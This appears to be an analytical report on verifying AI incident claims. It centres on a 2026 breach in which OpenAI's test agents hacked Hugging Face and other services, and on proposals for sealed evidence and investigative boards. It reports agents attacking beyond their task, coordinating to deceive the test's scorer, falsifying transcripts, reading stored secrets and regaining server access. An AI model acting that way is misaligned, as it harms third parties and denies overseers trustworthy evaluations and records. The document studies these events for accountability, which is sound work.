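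Hugging Face had something to gain once it knew who was responsible. OpenAI gave it access to a programme for security teams and quoted its chief executive, Clem Delangue, in the announcement. On 25 July Delangue said he had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. These interests are a reason to read Hugging Face's later statements with some care, but they don't explain the notice unless the two companies had arranged everything beforehand.

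The report to the FBI is limited evidence. Hugging Face's notice mentions only "law enforcement agencies", and an anonymous source told Reuters that the company had called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI. The FBI declined to comment to several news organisations, so nobody outside has confirmed what it was told or when. The report counts as evidence mainly because Hugging Face would have taken a risk by reporting an invented crime.

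JFrog confirmed in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that the flaws in its software were real and previously unknown, and it issued a fix to its customers. JFrog is unlikely to have invented security flaws in its own product to help a customer's publicity. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, found that the release notes credited OpenAI staff with discovering eight flaws. OpenAI discovered some of these in a later review, so the agents may not have used all eight.

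JFrog's praise for the speed of the repair deserves less trust. JFrog wrote that OpenAI had a "fully patched system" less than two days after "the first security event". Agents had gained control on 26 June, so this can be right only if the count starts on 5 July, when staff discovered the takeover. The agents also found more previously unknown flaws in the same software within days of the repair.

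The last outside confirmation came from Modal, which rents out computing power. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the agent had used a program that a Modal customer had left unprotected on the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). He said Modal's platform "was not compromised in any way". Axios still described Modal as a second hacked company, and Hugging Face amended its technical timeline to clarify that Modal itself had not been breached.

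All this makes it very hard to believe that OpenAI invented the breach. But OpenAI could still have sent its models to attack Hugging Face on purpose, because a deliberate attack would have left much the same traces at all three companies. The main evidence against a deliberate attack is the outside investigators' finding that the agents were instructed to use only one specified weakness in an assigned target, and that agents recognised the attack was outside their task. The investigators relied on OpenAI's records for this, though forging more than a thousand long transcripts to fit Hugging Face's logs would have been an enormous job.

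A deliberate attack would also have been an odd risk to take for publicity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, and several states' attorneys general took an interest. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during tests, which made an accident easier to believe.

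### Advertising and blame

A company can use a real incident as advertising. OpenAI titled its announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which leaves out who attacked whom. The post described the hacking as "state-of-the-art" and ended by inviting security teams to apply for access to the same kind of models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that week that the incident showed how good the models were at security work.

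Timnit Gebru, who runs an AI research institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing", Combs reports. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow for *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, head of security at the software company Box, thought the story "a little too clean" because it made both companies look good. None of them claimed the breach was fake. Gebru thought OpenAI had underplayed it, and Hutchins said the real story was the company's recklessness.

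Newton rejected the stunt theory and doubted that any benefit to OpenAI outweighed the harm, but he accepted that the company might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of ability. The text of the announcement supports the critics on this point.

Another complaint was that talk of "rogue" models moved the blame from the company to its software. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that the companies were not saying "hey, we messed up with our experiment". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, said that if a chemical company's product ate through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood, people would demand accountability instead of admiring the chemical.

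The word "rogue" came from journalists and others, including Modal's Bubna, and doesn't appear in OpenAI's announcement. But the announcement did attribute the breach mostly to the models' skill and persistence, and it left out the warnings that staff had already seen. The August report gave the critics much better evidence by showing that people at OpenAI had switched off safeguards, let a test continue after the June alert, and restarted the tests two days after discovering the server takeover. According to Axios, the company also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their surroundings.

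The models' own behaviour still matters, because nobody appears to have told them to attack Hugging Face. Newton said that developers are responsible for their models but do not fully control them, and the later evidence supports both claims.

### How the first account changed

OpenAI called its findings preliminary on 21 July, and over the next five weeks much of the story changed.

| Subject | OpenAI's account on 21 July | Later account |
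|---|---|---|
| Why the agents attacked | To get the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked (outside review, 26 August) |
| Main model | "An even more capable pre-release model" | A research prototype never meant for release (28 July) |
| Other victims | None mentioned | Four accounts on four services (28 July) |
| Earlier signs | None mentioned | Notes between agents from May; server takeover (5 August); June alert (26 August) |
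| Damage at Hugging Face | Agents reached its production database | Agents ran code on 41 servers and took four private code repositories (26 August) |
| How OpenAI found out | Its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" | An alert six days after the intrusion ended, then a conversation with Hugging Face (5 August) |

Most of the changes made the incident look worse, which is evidence against OpenAI having exaggerated it. By August the company had also admitted that agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, stored in its own systems.

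OpenAI first described the main model as "pre-release", which suggested that customers might soon be able to buy something even better at hacking than GPT-5.6. A week later, when it was seeking government approval to release its most powerful model, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. Each description suited the company when it was published. The second is probably correct, but according to the August report, another internal model from the same family as the forthcoming Astra regained administrator access to the compromised server on 19 July, using material left behind by earlier agents.

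### The outside review

OpenAI's first post left many specialists unsatisfied. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Toner asked for far more information and that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has left the company, asked for a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, had posted thirteen points for OpenAI to explore. Days later, OpenAI let him look for some of the answers himself.

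OpenAI requested the review and agreed its terms on 29 July. Greenblatt worked with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, another non-profit, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no fee, though the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is 91 pages long.

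The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards, so Greenblatt (2026) and the press usually give the period as 7 to 13 July. The investigators had seven questions, including which models took part, what their instructions were, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the bad behaviour. This was a fair question, but it might also spread the blame to the people who wrote the test.

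On the first visit the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in drafts that this selection left gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied more. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

To check how complete their transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim. Even if they had traced all 100, they could have been 95 per cent confident only that the coverage was at least 97 per cent.

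The investigators' main correction was that the attack was mostly meant to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI had said on 21 July that the models broke into Hugging Face for the test's solutions, and most of the press repeated this. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, and within hours of making contact they had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. They worried that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and about 700 of them joined the attack. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had never switched on that check.

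Hugging Face could not have discovered the agents' motive from its logs, which recorded only what the agents did. OpenAI's mistake about the motive was understandable, since it had made the connection only a day earlier. The true motive is more troubling, because the agents were trying to deceive whoever marked the test. In its account of the intrusion, OpenAI's report, published the same day as the review, still describes agents looking for "models, datasets, and solutions".

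Wijk and colleagues inferred the agents' motive from reasoning that they mostly did not read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol was one of the two models in the attack and ran about 5 per cent of the agents. It made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They found no case of Sol lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

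The review had other weaknesses. Agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI had also selected nearly all the transcripts by looking for agents that used the main message board, so the review shows little about the tens of thousands of other agents in the same tests.

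OpenAI could remove non-public information from the review, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the investigators' private version. The investigators say they disclosed in the text any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented, and admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They stand by their findings, and the long list of limits they published is a good reason to believe them.

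Both organisations may also have been inclined to overstate the incident, because they work on the risks of AI and a serious incident makes that work look more urgent. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay published by Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident "absolutely wild" and a major warning shot.

The review did not test OpenAI's account of its own conduct. The agreement kept the review from covering the quality of the safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and they did not check its claims. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped validate some of OpenAI's findings, but it was working for the company's lawyers.

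OpenAI was still withholding much of the information at the end of August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report lacked the exact prompt given to the agents and, unlike Hugging Face's, contained no code. OpenAI identified one of the affected services only as "Organization 1" and had details of the main model's training removed from the outside review. Its report also doesn't explain why staff let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week.

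## What would make such claims easier to check?

OpenAI let outsiders review the Hugging Face breach on terms it had agreed to, but no developer appears to have allowed a similar review of its accusations of copying. Several arrangements could let outsiders check more, each testing a different part of a claim, such as when the company knew or who was responsible. Some would cost far more than others.

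### Sealing the evidence

A company can prove that it held certain evidence on a given date without showing the evidence to anyone at the time. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. A common function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. Even a tiny change to a file gives an unrelated hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has publicly shown how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

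In the invented timetable used earlier, a developer detects an intrusion on 14 April and publishes its account on 30 June. It could commit itself to its evidence in five steps:

1. On 14 April, staff put the server logs, the list of suspicious accounts and their own notes into one file and add a long random number.
2. They calculate the hash of the file and the number together.
3. They publish the hash somewhere the company can't later alter it, such as a newspaper or an independent timestamping service.
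4. On 30 June, the developer gives the file and the random number to an examiner.
5. The examiner repeats the calculation. If the result matches the published hash, the file existed by 14 April and nobody has changed it since.

The random number prevents guessing. If the file contained only a rival's name, anyone could hash the names of the six firms that US agencies accused in September 2026 and see which one matched.

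A match doesn't show that the evidence is true. A company that forged its logs on 13 April could hash them the next day, and the examiner would find a match. The hash also shows that the company had the file by a certain date, but not how much earlier. A developer that detected the intrusion in March could wait until April to hash the file, so the method does little to prevent the false discovery dates that Lin and She suspected. A company could also hash ten files, each blaming a different rival, and later reveal the one that suited it. To rule this out, the company would have to number its hashes publicly and let the examiner see the file behind each one.

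Sealed evidence would most help a company that people suspect of inventing an accusation for the occasion. OpenAI stopped an extraction campaign on 28 July 2026 and on 30 September blamed Moonshot for part of it. If it had published a hash of its case file every week, an examiner could now check when Moonshot's name first appeared. The investigation would explain little of the delay if the name was already in the July file, and most of it if the name first appeared in mid-September. The weekly hashes also wouldn't alert anyone, because the company would publish one whether or not it had found anything.

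A company can also seal a large set of records and later reveal only a few. Suppose it hashes each of 16 million exchanges separately, each with its own random number. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeats this until one hash is left, and publishes that hash. To prove that an exchange was in the original set, the company needs to show only that exchange, its random number and 24 other hashes. An examiner could pick 300 exchanges at random and leave the rest unread. If all 300 looked like distillation, the examiner could be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of the 16 million did.

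Logs are harder to forge if software seals them automatically, before anyone knows which records will matter. A developer that sent an outside body a hash of its logs every hour couldn't later invent months of traffic to support an accusation. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a House bill that would give NIST, the federal standards agency, a year after enactment to write standards for tamper-proof logs of what AI agents do. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. Tamper-proof logs could have helped them, but only if the agents had no access to those logs.

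The calculations cost almost nothing. The main drawback is legal risk, because a sealed and dated file records what staff knew that day, and a court could order the company to open it.

### What a deadline does to the date

If the law forces companies to publish soon after discovery, a convenient date is weaker evidence of deliberate timing. In the invented year with 12 notable events, where any date within seven days of an event is convenient, a company that ignores the calendar lands on a convenient date about 40 per cent of the time. A company that looks for a convenient date will find one about 94 per cent of the time if it can wait up to 60 days, but about 53 per cent of the time if it must publish within seven. If a third of companies try to time their announcements, a convenient date raises the probability that a particular company did so to 54 per cent under the 60-day limit, but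 only to 40 per cent under the seven-day limit.

A strict disclosure deadline would limit when a company could announce a real incident, but not an invented one, since the company could invent the discovery date too. A convenient date would therefore be less reason to suspect that a company had timed the announcement of a real incident, and more reason to doubt that the incident happened.

This assumes that the deadline applies to a public announcement. Most existing rules require only a confidential report, and the company can still choose when to tell the public. The report would at least give officials a dated record.

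Companies can also influence when a reporting deadline begins. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to tell the US Department of Commerce about certain dangerous incidents within seven days of discovering them, PYMNTS reports. A company can delay "discovery" by asking for more analysis or leaving an alert with junior staff. It can also spend little on monitoring, so a deadline that begins at discovery gives companies more time if they do less to detect incidents.

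A breach in Australia shows how much time such a rule could leave out. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that OpenAI learned of the breach in August. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it wrote to a general government inbox. Even if OpenAI found out on the last day of August, a seven-day limit would have expired on 7 September, but it would not have counted the time between the breach and its discovery.

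Legislators could instead count the reporting deadline from the first alert, but officials would then receive more false alarms and vaguer reports. Requiring every report to list when the company received the first alert, confirmed the incident, identified who was responsible and privately notified anyone would have fewer drawbacks. Companies now often omit these dates from blog posts, but they would take a greater risk by giving a false date in an official report.

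### Who gets to see the evidence

Dates and hashes can't show whether the evidence is any good, so somebody outside the company has to examine it.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Reviewer chosen by the company | Public investigator who can demand evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evidence | The company that shares it | The company, after negotiation | The investigator |
| What it can check best | Whether other developers saw the same activity | What happened and what the AI did | Any part of the claim, including when staff knew |
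| What the public learns | Usually nothing | A report the company may be able to cut | Findings, without the most sensitive details |
| Main cost | Some staff time | More staff time and some loss of control | Public money, a long wait and legal risk for the company |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2023, have all made a voluntary agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Its *FMF Information Sharing* lists possible culprits, methods of attack and technical indicators as examples of what members may share. By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

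This kind of sharing can confirm that querying took place. If Google's own logs contain the addresses Anthropic reported, Anthropic didn't invent them. Sharing is less helpful for identifying who was responsible, because once Anthropic has circulated a list of addresses labelled "Moonshot", Google may match the addresses and simply adopt the label. The Forum could ask members to submit their own conclusions before they see anyone else's, and publish how many agreed. Outsiders might still hesitate to rely on the result, since the members compete with the firms they accuse.

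A reviewer from outside the industry would have less at stake. Invited reviewers can find mistakes, as METR and Redwood Research did when they corrected OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face. But as Johnson notes, the companies control the scope, terms and length of such work. To check an accusation of distillation, a reviewer could sample the exchanges, inspect the evidence linking accounts to the rival's staff and ask the rival for its explanation. The result would be more convincing if the company let someone else pick the reviewer and promised to publish the conclusion whatever it was.

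California may soon have a list of auditors who could check such claims. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that one new state law provides for independent organisations to assess the risks of frontier models, and that another creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. As IAPP describes them, neither law requires a company to show an auditor its evidence that a model was stolen or hacked.

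### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest precedent for a public investigator is the US Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, loosely modeling it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. According to Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, it completed three reviews, which covered a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, a hacking group called Lapsus$, and a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service by hackers linked to China. Greene knows the board well but is not a neutral source, since he led the drafting of Biden's order and later sat on the board.

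The Microsoft review is the best evidence that such a board can correct a company's account. In a September 2023 post about the intrusion, Microsoft said the hackers had probably taken a secret key from a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. The board found that Microsoft had no evidence or logs showing this. Microsoft admitted to the board in November that the post was inaccurate but did not update it until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the board, according to findings quoted by TechTarget. The intrusion was real, but without access to Microsoft's records, outsiders could hardly have discovered that the company's explanation lacked evidence.

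The board had no power to demand evidence, so Microsoft's cooperation was voluntary. Greene thinks another company might refuse, and would give the board a limited power to compel cooperation, perhaps with approval from outside officials. At the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' hearing *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), the security executive Tarah Wheeler supported such a power only for an independent agency with full-time investigators. The board's part-time members included people from industry, who might use the power against competitors. A Google employee investigating OpenAI, for example, would have a conflict of interest. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said at the same hearing that a board with no possible conflicts would know too little about the systems it investigated. He suggested a core of full-time members, with substitutes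 for anyone who had to step aside.

The Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025. This ended the board's unfinished review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. The order that created the board remained in force, but by September 2025 the administration had appointed no new members. Senators have asked the government to re-establish the board (Barnabi, *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*).

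### Senator Markey's bill

On 24 September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would nominate its five members and the Senate would confirm them to five-year terms. No party could hold more than three seats. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would not assign legal fault or liability.

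The bill covers much less than its name suggests. Johnson reports that the board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure, along with near misses. So it would have no obvious authority to review distillation or the theft of a model's weights by a human hacker. The Hugging Face breach might also fall outside its main remit, unless officials treated Hugging Face as critical infrastructure. Anthropic's 2025 espionage case could qualify if the hackers got into an American agency or financial institution, but Anthropic didn't name the victims.

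An act of Congress would protect the board better than an executive order, but not completely. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has a very similar design, with five members confirmed by the Senate and no more than three from one party. President Trump fired its Democratic members early in 2025, and the one remaining member could not issue a board report, according to Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025).

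There is no public sign that Markey's bill had advanced by early December 2026. The current Congress ends in January, and someone would then have to reintroduce it. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a separate bipartisan proposal from November. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a hearing where Democrats on the House Oversight Committee promised to investigate AI companies starting in January, while Republicans wanted officials to use existing laws first. One witness suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could act against deceptive practices, which might include a false incident claim used as advertising.

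### Public incident databases

Public databases are much cheaper than a board of investigators, but they check very little. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, and a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rely largely on news stories. An entry on Anthropic's espionage report could link to forty stories that took nearly all their facts from Anthropic. Incidents that no reporter hears about don't appear, so a database of this kind would have missed the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI until July 2024.

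A fair test of disclosure timing needs a complete list of a company's public claims, which a database could provide. The database would be more useful if its editors also recorded the date of each step, the evidence shown, any source independent of the company, and later corrections. A bill summarised in Quiver Quantitative's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have NIST create a federal system for reporting AI flaws, including incidents and misuse. Reporting would be voluntary, so companies could leave out anything embarrassing.

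### The case for secrecy

ITPro reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the July breach for the industry to study. Publishing everything would let the most people check a claim, but companies have valid reasons to resist doing so.

The strongest argument against publishing evidence is that it could expose how companies detect intruders. But a company can withhold that information and still disclose other details. In its September accusation, OpenAI explained the attackers' method, which Johnson describes as copying encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asking the model to decrypt it in another, but withheld its evidence for blaming Moonshot. A confidential reviewer could examine that evidence without revealing it to Moonshot. However, Moonshot couldn't challenge evidence it hadn't seen, so the reviewer would have to look for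 innocent explanations on its behalf.

**Customers' privacy** is harder to protect, because the logs contain conversations and resellers mix the accused firm's traffic with other people's. A reviewer can read a random sample with the names removed and judge whether the requests look like distillation. To judge who sent them, the reviewer also needs addresses and payment details, which identify people. A company could let a few reviewers see those details on its own premises, as banks do with auditors, but some customers would still object.

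Confidential review does the least to reduce **legal risk**. A reviewer's notes can become evidence in a lawsuit, and new laws could increase companies' liability. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents. Companies also worry about who will see the information they share. During the Salt Typhoon investigation, Greene found that companies feared the government's cyber defence agency would pass what they told it to the review board.

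John Miller, who represented an association of 80 technology companies at the Senate hearing, wanted to bar anyone from using material given to the board in lawsuits or enforcement, or obtaining it through a freedom of information request. This would encourage companies to talk, but it could let them protect damaging records by handing them over. One compromise would be to follow air-crash law, under which US courts can't admit the NTSB's conclusions in suits for damages but can admit its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI incidents could protect what a company told the board while leaving its original logs open to anyone with a valid legal claim to them.
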